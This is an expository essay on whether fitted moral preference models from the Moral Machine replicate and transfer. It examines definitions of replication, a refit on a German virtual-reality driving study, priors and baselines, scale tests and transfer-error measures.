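Transport researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because planners use models of today's travel choices to forecast demand up to thirty years ahead. Fox and Hess (2010), in *Review of evidence for temporal transferability of mode-destination models*, distinguish tests of whether the parameters are equal from tests of how well the old model predicts. They take transferability to mean a model's usefulness in the new context, which doesn't require equal parameters. The two kinds of test can give different results. A review from the National Academies Press describes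 studies in which models of how people choose between means of transport seemed reasonably transferable within a city region, although their parameters changed over time.

So the five claims run only roughly from least to most demanding. Successful transfer is the most demanding result only when some of the new dilemmas depend on the trade-offs. It is also more demanding if researchers score the predicted probabilities as well as the predicted choices. Doubling every weight leaves the trade-offs and predicted choices unchanged, but it raises a 73% prediction to 88%. The overall size of the weights, called the scale, rises as people's choices become less noisy.

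Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. The National Academies say that if one result replicates another, the reverse must also hold. That works for comparing trade-offs, but in the example the original weights are 18 percentage points less accurate than refitted ones at predicting the second survey. If the first survey has the same five dilemmas and its respondents follow the original weights, the second survey's weights are only 8 points less accurate there. The first group's choices are closer to an even split, so predicting the wrong side reduces accuracy less.

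"Equal within error" also needs care, because imprecise estimates can easily meet this standard. The trade-off for a child differs by 0.5 between the two surveys. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the difference is about 0.42, and chance could easily produce the gap. If each has a standard error of 0.05, the gap is about seven times its standard error, too large to plausibly be chance. The National Academies suggest setting one threshold for replication and another for non-replication, and calling anything between them indeterminate. A second survey of a hundred people may well give an indeterminate result.

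Held-out accuracy can't substitute for any of this, however large the dataset. Busemeyer and Wang show that when researchers split a very large sample at random, both parts converge on the same population figures. A model that fits the first part better will almost certainly predict the second part better, so the second part adds almost no information. Under the alternative they formalise, the generalization criterion, researchers estimate a model's parameters under one experimental design and keep them fixed while predicting choices under another. *Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* applies this to eight models of how people learn to gamble. Each participant played two gambling games, and the parameters estimated from one game were used to predict that person's choices in the other. Only the task changed in that test, whereas independent moral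 datasets usually differ in both the task and the people.

### Repeating a procedure or testing a claim

Researchers also disagree about what a replication is for. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, say that the usual definition, repeating a study's procedure to see whether the finding recurs, is "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". Nobody can repeat an earthquake or an election, and a survey that moves from the United States to the Philippines may need translating. It is unclear how much a team can change and still be repeating the procedure.

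Nosek and Errington propose that a replication is a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about an earlier claim, so a matching result must raise confidence in the claim and a mismatch must lower it. Psychologists distinguish direct replications, which stay close to the original procedure, from conceptual replications, which test the same idea by other means. Nosek and Errington argue that many conceptual replications fail the second condition, because researchers count a success as support but blame a failure on the change of method. They call such a study a generalizability test.

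The philosopher Edouard Machery also wants to end the argument over direct and conceptual replication, but he keeps the focus on the experiment. In *What Is a Replication?* (2020), he says a replication draws a new sample of the components that the original experiment treated as random factors and keeps the other components fixed. A factor is random when the cases in the study represent a larger population, as participants usually do. The only purpose of a replication is to find out whether the original experiment is reliable. Machery considers the notion of conceptual replication confused.

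His proposal has critics. Matarese, in *Against the Resampling Account of Replication*, defends the distinction between direct and conceptual replication and calls the proposal a misleading "semantic shift". Fletcher, Jones and Rothman (2021), in *Discussion*, argue that his account of what replications do differs little from existing ones and is too restrictive about what researchers may generalise from replications. Munger, in *Against Replication*, criticises Nosek and Errington's definition as an attempt to reconcile social science with the traditions of natural science by changing what "replication" means.

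The simplest case for moral preference models is to repeat the study with another 99 Danish visitors and newly generated dilemmas. This would be a replication under both accounts, because the original visitors and dilemmas each represented a larger population.

Suppose a team gives Danes the same kinds of dilemma as written descriptions instead of pictures. On Machery's account this is a different experiment, because the pictures were a fixed part of the original website, not a sample from a range of media. For Nosek and Errington, whether the written survey is a replication depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the weights describe what Danes value, the survey is a replication, because changing the pictures to text shouldn't alter the weights much, and a large change should reduce confidence in the claim. It isn't a replication if the claim is only about answers on the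 Moral Machine.

Nosek and Errington's definition seems more useful here, because people who want to build moral weights into a machine need to know whether the weights hold when the questionnaire changes. But under this definition, whether a study is a replication depends on what people expect, and they can revise their expectations after seeing an unwelcome result. Nosek and Errington therefore want researchers to commit themselves beforehand. They also think it makes sense to stay close to the original procedure while theory is immature, since nobody yet knows which details matter. Moral choice modelling is probably at that stage, which is a good reason to repeat a study with another hundred Danes before changing the medium.

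### When different weights are a finding

Suppose a team fits the same model to people in a country from the Moral Machine's Eastern cluster and finds that the trade-off between youth and number of lives is half the Danish figure. Whether this counts as a failed replication depends on what the original paper claimed.

Kim and colleagues do not claim that people everywhere make this trade-off at the Danish rate, so the result need not count against them. They introduce group norms by citing anthropological work on how widely societies differ, with some emphasising respect for the elderly and others the protection of the young. On their account, the new weights could be correct for the new population. A lower weight for youth would also support Awad and colleagues' finding about the Eastern cluster, whereas a weight equal to the Danish one would count against it.

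New data could more easily contradict other claims that Kim and colleagues make. They say that their model "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas". Different weights in another country wouldn't contradict this claim, but it would be doubtful if simpler models consistently performed better, or if a weighted sum repeatedly mispredicted the same kind of choice. The group norm for Denmark is a claim about Danes, so a second Danish sample could contradict it. Kim and colleagues also describe the individual weights as a person's moral principles. If the same person had very different weights in a driving simulator, it would be hard to maintain that the website had measured their principles.

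The averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues is a rule for combining the preferences of the people who answered, so finding different weights among German respondents would not refute it. It would give German regulators a reason not to use the model, because the average would not represent the people on German roads.

If every group can have its own norm, a defender of the model could attribute every mismatch to the population, and no set of weights would ever count against the model. Kim and colleagues say that a group can be a country, a culture or a region, and almost any two samples differ in one of these. The National Academies recommend that authors discuss the limits they expect on their results, including which features of the method others could change without affecting the outcome and which must stay the same. For a moral preference model, that would mean naming the population,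 the range of dilemmas and the ways of asking for which the weights should hold.

An unexpected limit on a result can still be genuine. Nosek and Errington recount how Otto Loewi showed that a nerve in frogs releases a chemical that slows the heart, an experiment that he and others later failed to repeat. He had originally used winter frogs, while the failed attempts used summer frogs, whose hearts respond much less to the chemical. This explanation was more than an excuse because later experiments supported the revised claim. A team that attributes a difference in moral weights to nationality can test its explanation too, by asking people of both nationalities the same questions in the same way.

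## Refitting the model on a second dataset: the German driving study

Sivill wanted a second dataset both to check whether the results of Kim and colleagues were repeatable and to get away from the Moral Machine, a website that had turned moral choices into a game. The second dataset came from a driving experiment at Osnabrück University in Germany, and Sivill describes it as data from a traditional laboratory environment. It was independent of the Moral Machine because other researchers had collected it from other people, using other scenarios.

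### The driving experiment

In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017), each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and drove a car that travelled at a constant 36 km/h. (Sivill gives the speed as 36 miles per hour, which is 60% faster.) The car could use two lanes, and fog hid the road further ahead. When obstacles appeared in both lanes, the driver had four seconds to change lanes with the arrow keys. The software took control away 15 metres before the collision, and the screen went black just before the impact. All the people on the road were male, so that gender could not affect the choice.

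Every participant drove through the same 24 trials, once each, in random order. The trials were divided into five modules, on the number of people, their age, whether they were on the pavement, age and pavement together, and self-sacrifice. In the self-sacrifice module, the driver could avoid hitting a group only by steering into a chasm. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018) analyse the same drivers in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* and give percentages for 21 of the trials. The table combines these percentages with the counts that Faulhaber and colleagues report for the first module.

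| The driver's options | Most common choice | Share of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hit one man, or a group of two, four or six | One man | 96%, 94% and 96% |
| Hit a child or a standing adult | Standing adult | 90% |
| Hit a child or an old man | Old man | 91% |
| Hit a standing adult or an old man | Old man | 72% |
| Hit a child or a kneeling adult | Kneeling adult | 79% |
| Hit a kneeling adult or a standing adult | Standing adult | 62% |
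| Hit a kneeling adult or an old man | Old man | 67% |
| Hit one man on the pavement, or two on the road | Man on the pavement | 85% |
| Hit one man on the pavement, or three to seven on the road | Man on the pavement | About 92% |
| Drive into the chasm, or hit two, three or four men | Chasm | 52%, 57% and 63% |
| Drive into the chasm, or hit five, six or seven men | Chasm | About 70% |

The remaining three trials put children on the road and adults on the pavement, and most drivers again spared the children. Faulhaber and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour is largely utilitarian, by which they mean that drivers try to hit as few people as possible. The pavement made little difference to drivers' choices, although German law forbids driving on it.

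The self-sacrifice trials divided people far more than the other trials did. Bergmann and colleagues call 39% of the drivers altruists, because they chose the chasm every time, and 20% egoists, because they never did. Another 17% switched from saving themselves to saving the group once it was large enough. The other 24% followed none of these patterns consistently.

Some of the choices are hard to read as moral preferences. Faulhaber and colleagues included the kneeling adult, who is as tall as the child, to check whether drivers were merely avoiding the smaller figure. Bergmann and colleagues treat the same trials as a test of whether drivers protect someone who is more likely to be badly hurt, so a weight for "kneeling" could reflect either motive. Some participants in the chasm trials said afterwards that the car was too slow to kill anyone, and that they had preferred to stop it by hitting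 the group. Their choices would look as if they placed a high value on their own lives, when they may have expected only a few broken bones.

Sivill mentions 201 participants, while Faulhaber and colleagues analysed 189. The researchers tested 216 people, but 15 gave up because of nausea or because they disagreed with the experiment, which left 201. Faulhaber and colleagues then excluded another 12 who had failed the training trials more than six times. It is unclear whether Sivill's model included those 12. Including them would add noise, because someone who can't reliably steer around traffic cones may not hit the person they meant to hit.

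The experiment also differed less from the Moral Machine than Sivill suggests. The team tested 74 of the 216 people outside the university, in places such as the waiting rooms of the city hall and a vehicle inspection office. Two thirds of the drivers in the final sample were men and the average age was 24, roughly like the Moral Machine's visitors. Faulhaber and colleagues suspect that some young participants came mainly for the game-like technology. Participants were better supervised than on a website, but Sivill's worry about people who don't take the task seriously applies here too.

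### Six characters and six weights

Sivill had to replace the feature map before refitting the model. The six characters in the new map are the driver, a man, an old man, a boy, a kneeling man and pedestrians. "Pedestrians" presumably means people on the pavement, since the experiment had no other kind of figure. The six features are self-preservation, middle-aged, elderly, infancy, kneeling down and pedestrian. A six-by-six table links the characters to the features.

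The table has as many features as characters, so unless some features are redundant, six feature weights can reproduce any six character weights, and the two models make the same predictions. The refit therefore could not test whether grouping characters under shared features helps, one of the comparisons Kim and colleagues made. The refit also leaves out their weight for intervention. This probably did little harm, because the software randomised the starting lane in most trials, and Bergmann and colleagues found that the starting lane made no difference when one man stood against a group.

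Sivill kept the rest of the structure but estimated the weights differently. Kim and colleagues had looked for the single most probable set of weights, given the answers and the prior. Sivill used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many sets of weights and draws the more probable ones more often. The sampler made 1,000 tuning draws, then 5,000 more.

For this kind of model, sampling is safer than looking for the single most probable solution. That solution can be one in which everybody has identical weights, because the bell curve around the norm grows infinitely tall as its width shrinks to zero. The samples also show how uncertain each weight is, which a team needs to know before it calls two trade-offs equal. Sivill plots the distributions of the six group weights but doesn't give numerical values for them. However, the refit changed both the estimation method and the data, so if the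 model had predicted badly, nobody could have told which change was responsible.

Sivill compared the model with two benchmarks. One gives all six features a weight of 1 for everybody, which comes close to counting lives. The other is a "flat" model without the group structure, which could correspond to either the second or the third of Kim and colleagues' original benchmarks. Its formula has one set of weights for everybody, like the second. But Sivill describes it as assuming that one person's preferences give no information about another's, which fits the third, where each respondent has separate weights.

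The full model predicted held-out answers with 82% accuracy, better than both the flat model and the equal-weights model. Its lead over the flat model shows that individual differences help prediction if the flat model uses the same weights for every driver, or that other drivers' answers help if it fits each driver separately. Sivill argues that because the full and flat models both beat equal weights, moral principles unique to individuals probably exist. That doesn't follow if the flat model uses shared weights, since it could then beat equal weights just because drivers in general value a child more than an old man.

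### Whether 82% is high

The 50% accuracy of a coin toss is too low a standard for these trials. When one man stood against two, only 7 of 189 drivers hit the pair, so the rule "spare the larger group" correctly predicts 96% of those choices. Based on the percentages in the table, a model that always followed this rule, and tossed a coin when the numbers were equal, would correctly predict about 72% of the choices across the 21 trials. If it spared the younger person instead of tossing a coin, it would correctly predict 79%.

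The study omits the most informative baseline, which is to predict each driver's choice from what most of the other drivers did in the same trial. This needs no features, only that every participant faced the same 24 trials, which they did. It would be right about 80% of the time on the 21 trials in the table. Whatever the results of the other three, the average over all 24 would be between 76% and 82%.

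So the model, with six weights per driver, seems to have scored about two percentage points higher than a list of 24 majority choices would. The comparison is rough because Sivill does not state how the data were split into training and test answers, but it suggests that most of the 82% comes from agreement among the drivers.

A model of individuals should have been able to do better. In the six self-sacrifice trials, the majority choice is right only 64% of the time, yet 59% of the drivers made the same choice in all six. For those drivers, predicting that they would repeat an earlier answer would always be right. Even if that prediction were right only half the time for everybody else, accuracy in these trials would be 80%, and the average over all 21 trials would rise to 84%. This assumes the training data contain at least one answer from each driver in the self-sacrifice trials. Such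 a crude rule might have matched or beaten the hierarchical model, and it would have been a much harder test than equal weights.

We can learn little from comparing the 82% with the lower accuracies that other researchers obtained on Moral Machine data. Agrawal and colleagues' model predicted 57.1% of Moral Machine decisions when every character had the same weight, and 73.2% when each character had a free weight. Counting lives does much better on the German trials because so many of them set one person against a group, while only one of the Moral Machine's six contrasts is about numbers.

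A model can also predict accurately when its weighted sum is faulty. Drivers hit the larger group about as rarely when it had two members as when it had six. If the model uses the same weights for everybody, the 96% of drivers who spared the larger group when it had one extra member imply a utility difference of 3.3. Five extra lives should then make a difference of 16, and practically nobody should hit the group of six, but seven drivers did. They may have slipped or wanted to see what would happen, and the model has no term for either. The model's error doesn't reduce its accuracy, because it still predicts the right side for the other 182 drivers.

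### What the priors changed

Much of Sivill's paper is about the assumptions that Kim and colleagues built into their priors. Sivill replaced these assumptions in turn and reported the effect on accuracy, mostly in charts.

The first change was to η, the setting of the LKJ prior on the correlations between weights. Sivill tried several values and found the highest accuracy at η = 1, which Sivill takes as a sign that the original value of 2 was chosen for practical reasons. But with six features there are only 15 correlations, and the prior is weak. Each correlation has a 95% prior probability of being between −0.63 and 0.63 at η = 2, and between −0.71 and 0.71 at η = 1. Such a small change is unlikely to matter much. The same η is considerably more restrictive with the original model's 18 features, so the German result can't show that 2 was a bad choice there.

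The next change, which seems more important, was to the spread, meaning how far individual weights typically lie from the group norm. Sivill says that Kim and colleagues used a narrow bell curve as the prior for the spread. Their paper gives no such prior, so readers can't check this. But Max Kleiman-Weiner, one of Kim's co-authors, reviewed Sivill's paper for the journal, which makes the description more likely to be right.

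Sivill instead used a half-Cauchy distribution, which peaks at zero and has a very long tail. With Sivill's scale of 10, half of the probability lies above 10 and 6% lies above 100. These values are very large for a logistic model, in which a utility difference of 3 already gives a probability of 95%, so under this prior the estimate of how much people differ depends almost entirely on the data. Accuracy improved, and Sivill reports that the improvement was statistically significant.

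A wider spread would help, probably because a prior that permits only a narrow one can keep the model mispredicting drivers who consistently refuse to sacrifice themselves. Suppose that in the self-sacrifice trials the group norm favours the chasm by a utility difference of 1, and one driver has refused it four times. If the spread is 0.5, the most probable value for this driver is still 0.4 in favour of the chasm, so the model predicts self-sacrifice with a probability of 60% and is wrong again. If the spread is 3, the value falls to −2.3 and the probability to 9%.

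The German drivers did differ that much. Among those with a clear pattern, about half gave up their own lives for as few as two people, while about a quarter refused to do so even for seven. If the value of one's own life, measured in other people's lives, followed a bell curve, the curve would have to be very wide, with its centre just below two and a standard deviation of about eight. These data therefore don't rule out the bell curve that Wiedeman and colleagues worried about, but they count against a narrow one.

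Sivill also replaced the bell curves for the weights themselves with Student's t-distribution, which has a similar shape but heavier tails. With the five degrees of freedom used here, a value more than three units of scale from the centre has a 3% probability, compared with 0.3% under a bell curve. This makes unusual people less improbable, so the model pulls their weights less strongly towards the norm. A model that combined the new priors had the highest accuracy on one division of the data, but the model with only the half-Cauchy prior varied least across divisions.

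Sivill asks whether consistency or the highest accuracy matters more. Consistency matters more in a study of repeatability, because the best score on a single division of the data is partly due to luck, and a second team would have no reason to expect the same luck.

### Questionnaire answers as a prior

The highest accuracy in the paper, 85.5%, came from a different kind of change. After driving, the participants had rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from 1 to 7. Sivill treats these ratings as a person's deontological beliefs, that is, beliefs about which acts are right or wrong in themselves rather than because of their consequences. In the new model, the prior for a driver's weights has its centre halfway between the group norm and that driver's ratings:

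centre = (group norm + questionnaire rating) / 2

The new model may predict choices better simply because it has more information about each driver. The original model's only information about a driver is some of that driver's choices, while the new one also includes whether the driver believes in putting oneself first. Extra information about a person usually makes their choices easier to predict, whatever kind of moral theory it belongs to. This explanation is simpler than Sivill's, which treats the result as support for a psychological theory that people balance consequences against moral rules. The improvement does not show that the original priors were wrong.

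A more serious problem is that participants filled in the questionnaire after they had driven. Someone who had just run over seven people to save himself may have agreed more readily that self-protection comes first. In that case, the ratings partly reflect the choices the model is supposed to predict. In a fair test, participants would answer the questions before driving, preferably on another day.

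The formula also adds a rating between 1 and 7 to a weight in the units of the logistic function. If the norm for self-preservation is 1, a rating of 7 moves the centre to 4 and a rating of 1 leaves it at 1, so even the strongest disagreement with the statement can't move it below the norm. Sivill doesn't say whether the ratings were rescaled first. If they weren't, some of the improvement may be due to the choice of a seven-point scale.

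Accuracy with this prior varied widely between splits of the data. Sivill takes this to mean that some people rely more on moral rules than others. That may be right, but unstable estimates or small test sets could also cause the variation. To find out, one could check whether the questionnaire improves predictions for the same drivers in every split.

### Choosing a prior by its test score

Sivill compared the priors by their accuracy on held-out answers and reported those same accuracies as the results, which makes the best prior look better than it is. Suppose five models have the same true accuracy of 82% and each is scored on 900 answers. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five scores would be 1.5 points too high on average. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, because models tested on the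 same answers tend to get scores that are too high or too low together, but the improvements being measured are only a few points.

The usual precaution is to divide the data into three parts, one for fitting the model, one for choosing the prior and one for a single final score. With a second dataset, Sivill could have taken a better precaution by choosing the priors on the German data and then testing whether they also beat the original priors on Moral Machine answers. Without that test, the criticism that the original priors were "too specific to represent the data" applies only to the German data, which Kim and colleagues did not try to represent.

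Sivill also reports how the priors affected accuracy but not how they affected the weights. The effect on the weights matters more to anyone who reads them as moral preferences. With 24 answers from each of nearly 200 people, the group norm probably depends little on the prior. An individual's weights depend on it much more, as the driver who refused the chasm shows. Two priors could give that driver opposite preferences and hardly change the overall accuracy.

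### How much of the original result came back

The refit confirms the weakest claim, that the same kind of model predicts new choices better than chance, and partly reproduces the ranking of the models. These results are evidence for the approach, given how different the two experiments were. The evidence would be stronger if Sivill had included all three original benchmarks and clearly identified the flat model.

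There is much less evidence about the weights. Sivill found a higher weight for infancy than for the elderly, which agrees with the worldwide preference for sparing the young, but most people would have guessed that before seeing either dataset. Many of the original features, such as being female, a doctor or a criminal, have no counterpart among the German avatars, so nobody can check the order of their weights.

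Sivill reports no trade-offs, and the German trials would not determine them well. Only one of the 24 trials sets age directly against number, with one child on the road and two adults on the pavement. Otherwise, the trade-off has to be estimated by comparing separate trials. If everybody is given the same weights, the 90% who spared a child over an adult imply a bonus of 2.2 for the child. The trial with one man against two implies a value of 3.3 for an additional adult, so the bonus is worth 0.7 of an adult. But the trial with one man against six, where the group has five additional members, implies a value of only 0.65 for each, so the bonus is worth 3.4 adults. Both sets of weights predict the majority choice in all three trials, so comparing their accuracy on those choices doesn't show which set is better.

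Sivill never compared the original weights with the new ones, and never used the original weights to predict a German driver's choice. A further test, on a more varied set of dilemmas, also estimated new weights. Any difference found by comparing the two sets of weights could have had many causes. The German participants were driving the car themselves rather than judging what it should do, they had four seconds to decide, and they saw different characters. They also wore a headset, but this may matter least, since Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, found that virtual reality and text produced similar choices.

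Nobody appears to have refitted the model to another independent set of human choices since. Wiedeman and colleagues used the same hierarchical structure a year later, but their participants were simulated. The University of Bristol's record of Sivill's paper lists five citations in Scopus. The evidence that this model works outside the Moral Machine therefore still comes from one researcher's analysis of about 200 people, most of them young, who took part in a student project in Osnabrück.

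## Carrying fitted weights to new data without refitting

Transfer is a harder test than Sivill's refit because the original weights stay fixed when predicting choices in the second dataset. Researchers then refit the same model to that dataset and compare the two sets of predictions.

Anyone who built moral weights into a machine would be applying them, without refitting, to people and situations that the survey had not included. Transport planners forecast in the same way. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Daniel McFadden, who in 1974 predicted demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rapid transit system.

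Frozen weights can predict badly for several reasons. For example, the second group may answer less consistently than the first, even if both groups value the same things.

### Preference and noise in one number

The logistic formula treats an option's appeal as a utility that the model can describe plus a random part that it can't. Nobody can observe the size of the random part. If all of a person's preferences became twice as strong and the random part also doubled, every choice would stay the same. Researchers therefore fix the random part at a standard size, and the fitted weights absorb the difference:

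fitted weight = scale × strength of preference

Suppose a model fitted to one dataset has a weight of 1.0 for each person and an extra 0.5 for a child, while the same model fitted to another dataset has weights of 0.5 and 0.25. In both groups, the bonus for a child is worth half a person. Noisier answers shrink all the weights together and could explain the whole difference, so the smaller weights don't show that the second group cares half as much about saving lives.

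If one option saves two more adults than the other, the first group's weights give a utility difference of 2, and the model predicts that 88% of people will choose to save the larger group. In the second dataset the true difference is 1, and 73% choose it. The frozen weights still give the more popular option the higher utility, so they predict 73% of the choices correctly, the same as the refitted weights, and accuracy doesn't reveal that the 88% prediction was too high.

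Log loss measures how well predicted probabilities match people's choices. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose, so lower values are better. The frozen weights predict an 88% chance of choosing the larger group, which gives a loss of 0.127 when someone chooses it and 2.127 when someone doesn't. With 73% of the second group of respondents choosing it, the average loss is 0.665, compared with 0.582 for the refitted weights and 0.693 for a coin toss. The frozen weights therefore lose about three quarters of the model's advantage over a coin toss. If fewer than 72% of these respondents chose the larger group, the frozen weights would score worse than a coin toss, even while favoring the more popular side every time.

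A car that only has to choose a side doesn't need probabilities, so a wrong scale for the weights does no harm. The scale does matter for estimating how divided people are. It also matters when averaging weights from several surveys, because the survey with the most consistent answers will have the largest weights and therefore the most influence on the average.

Scale can differ between people as well as between datasets. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument among choice modellers that much of the apparent variety in people's weights comes from differences in scale, which make all of one person's weights larger or smaller together. This makes the correlations that Kim and colleagues estimated harder to interpret. If everybody made the same trade-offs but some people answered more carefully, the careful people would have larger weights for both infancy and pregnancy.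 The two weights would be correlated across people even if people don't associate the two concepts.

### Testing whether only the scale differs

In 1993, Swait and Louviere proposed a test that separates a difference in scale from a difference in preferences. Jin, Jiang and colleagues describe the procedure in two steps in *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* (2017). Both steps use the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to all the observed choices together.

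In the first step, researchers fit the model to each dataset separately and add the two log-likelihoods to get L₁. They then combine the datasets and fit a single set of weights, but multiply every feature in the second dataset by a number μ, which stands for its relative scale. They try different values of μ and keep the one with the highest log-likelihood, L₂. If the trade-offs are the same in both datasets, the combined model should fit almost as well as the separate ones. The test statistic is

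−2 × (L₂ − L₁)

which researchers compare with a chi-squared distribution. For a simple logistic model with K weights, the separate fits have 2K free numbers and the combined fit has K + 1, so the distribution has K − 1 degrees of freedom.

If the first step finds no significant difference, the second step sets μ to 1 and fits the combined model again, giving L₃. The statistic −2 × (L₃ − L₂), with one degree of freedom, tests whether the scales are also equal.

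Suppose the two datasets above have 1,000 answers each, half about saving one more adult and half about a child against an adult, and people choose in exactly the proportions their own group's weights predict. The first statistic is zero, because μ = 0.5 accounts for all of the difference between the datasets. The second is about 17, above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the researchers would correctly conclude that the groups make the same trade-offs with different amounts of noise. With 100 answers each, the second statistic would be 1.7, and they would miss the difference in noise.

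They could also miss a real difference in preferences. Suppose the second group's weights are 1.0 for a person and 0.25 for a child, so the bonus for a child is worth half as much as in the first group. With 1,000 answers per dataset, the first statistic would be about 3.2, just under the threshold. It would exceed the threshold in some samples by chance, but the test would fail to detect the halved trade-off more than half the time.

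Health researchers use the test routinely. In *Comparing internet and face-to-face surveys as methods for eliciting preferences*, Saloniki, Malley and colleagues (2019) interviewed 500 people in England at home and surveyed 1,001 online about which aspects of quality of life would matter most to them if they needed social care. They could combine the two datasets under the test as long as the scales could differ. Even so, 15 of 30 coefficients differed significantly between the surveys at first, though the differences were small, so passing the test does not mean that every weight matches.

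*Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports the opposite outcome for a choice experiment in South Africa and Zimbabwe. The first statistic was 44.47, indicating that preferences differed between the countries. The researchers could not then test the scale, because when trade-offs differ, one set of weights is not a multiple of the other. They modelled each location separately.

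Trade-offs don't depend on the scale, so researchers can also compare them directly. In a study of travel choices in Beijing, Jin and colleagues compared willingness to pay, the trade-off between a feature and money. They showed the name of each option, "bus" or "taxi", either as its heading or as a line in its description. The placement made no significant difference to the weights, but people seemed willing to pay slightly more for improvements such as a shorter journey when the names were headings.

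### Running the test with frozen weights

A frozen-weight test of a moral preference model would go like this:

1. Fix the weights, the feature map and the choice formula before looking at the new answers.
2. Describe the new scenarios with the old features, and set aside any scenario that depends on something the old model has no weight for.
3. Predict every remaining choice and calculate the accuracy and log loss.
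4. Multiply all the frozen weights by a single number, choose the number that fits the new answers best, and score the predictions again.
5. Refit all the weights to part of the new data and score them on the rest.

Fitted weights have to be used with the choice formula they were fitted with. If someone put Noothigattu and colleagues' weights into the logistic formula, a utility difference of 2 would give a choice probability of 88% instead of 98%, and they might attribute the mismatch to the new respondents.

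A model with individual differences needs more care, since new respondents have no individual weights yet. Using the group norm alone makes the predictions too confident. If the norm gives a utility difference of 2, but individual differences vary around it with a standard deviation of 2, the predicted probability for a new person is about 78%, whereas the norm alone gives 88%. It would be better to carry over the spread of the individual weights and the correlations between them too. A team could then use each new person's first eight answers to estimate that person's weights, as Kim and colleagues did, and predict the last five. This would test whether what the model learned from one group helps predict the choices of people outside it.

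Step 4 is an example of what Andrews and colleagues call partial transfer, in which researchers carry over some parameters and re-estimate others. The table gives log losses on the second dataset and shows why partial transfer is worthwhile. The first row is the example of the noisier dataset. The second row uses the same five dilemmas and the earlier pair of invented surveys, whose respondents weighed youth and lawbreaking differently.

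| What differs in the second dataset | Frozen weights | Frozen weights with a new scale | Refitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the noise | 0.665 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| The trade-offs | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.570 |

The frozen weights score almost equally badly in both cases. In the first case, adjusting one number recovers all of the lost score, so the original trade-offs hold. In the second, the same adjustment recovers about 6% of the loss.

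The best multiplier in the second case is about two thirds, even though the second group's answers are no noisier than the first's. It is low because the frozen weights often predict the wrong choice, and shrinking them makes those predictions less confident. A low estimate of the scale is therefore evidence of noise only if the two groups' trade-offs match.

### Three measures of transfer

Andrews and colleagues define three measures for comparing such results. All three work with any error metric, including log loss and the share of wrong predictions.

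transfer error = error of the old weights on the new data

normalized transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any candidate model fitted to the new data

transfer deterioration = transfer error / error of the same model refitted to the new data

The first measure depends on how predictable the new choices are, since any model will do badly on a survey full of evenly balanced dilemmas. Normalizing corrects for this by comparing the old weights with the best result researchers know how to get on the new data. Deterioration compares the model only with itself, so it indicates how much a team would gain by collecting new data and refitting.

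For the noisier dataset in the example, the transfer error is 0.665 and the deterioration is 0.665 / 0.582 = 1.14. The normalized error is also 1.14, because no model could predict that dataset better than the refitted one. When the trade-offs differ, the deterioration is 1.18, which is hardly any higher. If error is measured as the share of wrong predictions instead, the two cases are clearly different, with a deterioration of 1.00 for the noisier dataset and 1.65 for the one with different trade-offs. Reporting both kinds of error takes no extra effort and helps to identify the cause of the deterioration.

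A model can have low deterioration and still predict poorly. A model that always predicts 50% has a deterioration of 1 on every dataset, since refitting never changes it. Andrews and colleagues make the same point about any model whose errors are large but constant.

Ratios can also mislead when the best achievable error is small. Predicting the consistent group's choices with the noisy group's weights gives a log loss of 0.432, which refitting would reduce to 0.365. The increase in loss from using the old weights is 0.067, smaller than the 0.083 increase when the consistent group's weights predict the noisy group's choices, but the deterioration ratio is higher, at 1.18 compared with 1.14.

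Andrews and colleagues calculate the denominators on the same data they used for fitting, which they acknowledge is unfair to the transferred model. With 18 weights and 1,300 answers, this should give the refitted model an advantage of only about 0.007 in log loss. The advantage would be much larger for separate fits to individuals with a couple of dozen answers each. Holding back some of the new answers, as in step 5 above, avoids it.

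*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) defines a related measure, completeness, as the reduction in error a model achieves over a naive prediction, divided by the reduction the best possible prediction would achieve. With a coin toss as the naive prediction, the frozen weights have a completeness of about 0.26 in the noisier dataset and about 0.16 in the dataset with different trade-offs. A deterioration of 1.14 or 1.18 sounds harmless, so the completeness figures show the failure more clearly.

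### Simple models and flexible ones

Andrews and colleagues applied their measures to choices about risk. Their data came from 14 papers in experimental economics and covered 44 groups of participants. Each participant stated the certain payment they considered as good as a given lottery. The groups provided between 72 and 8,906 answers each.

The study compared two economic theories with two machine-learning methods. Expected utility theory has one parameter here, for how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four, which also allow people to misjudge probabilities and to treat losses differently from gains. The machine-learning methods, which contain no theory of how people choose, were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on the answers to similar lotteries.

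Within a group, the flexible methods had slightly lower errors than the two theories. Each flexible method had a lower error than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times the random forest's.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted every model to one group and used it to predict another group's answers, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of groups. The table gives the 5th to 95th percentile range.

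| Model | Normalized transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory, four parameters | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Kernel regression | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |
| Random forest | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |

All four models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but in the bad cases the flexible methods did far worse than the others. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs, but seldom by much, and its error was occasionally more than 30 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility had the lowest upper limit on both measures, even though it ranked last on held-out accuracy within groups.

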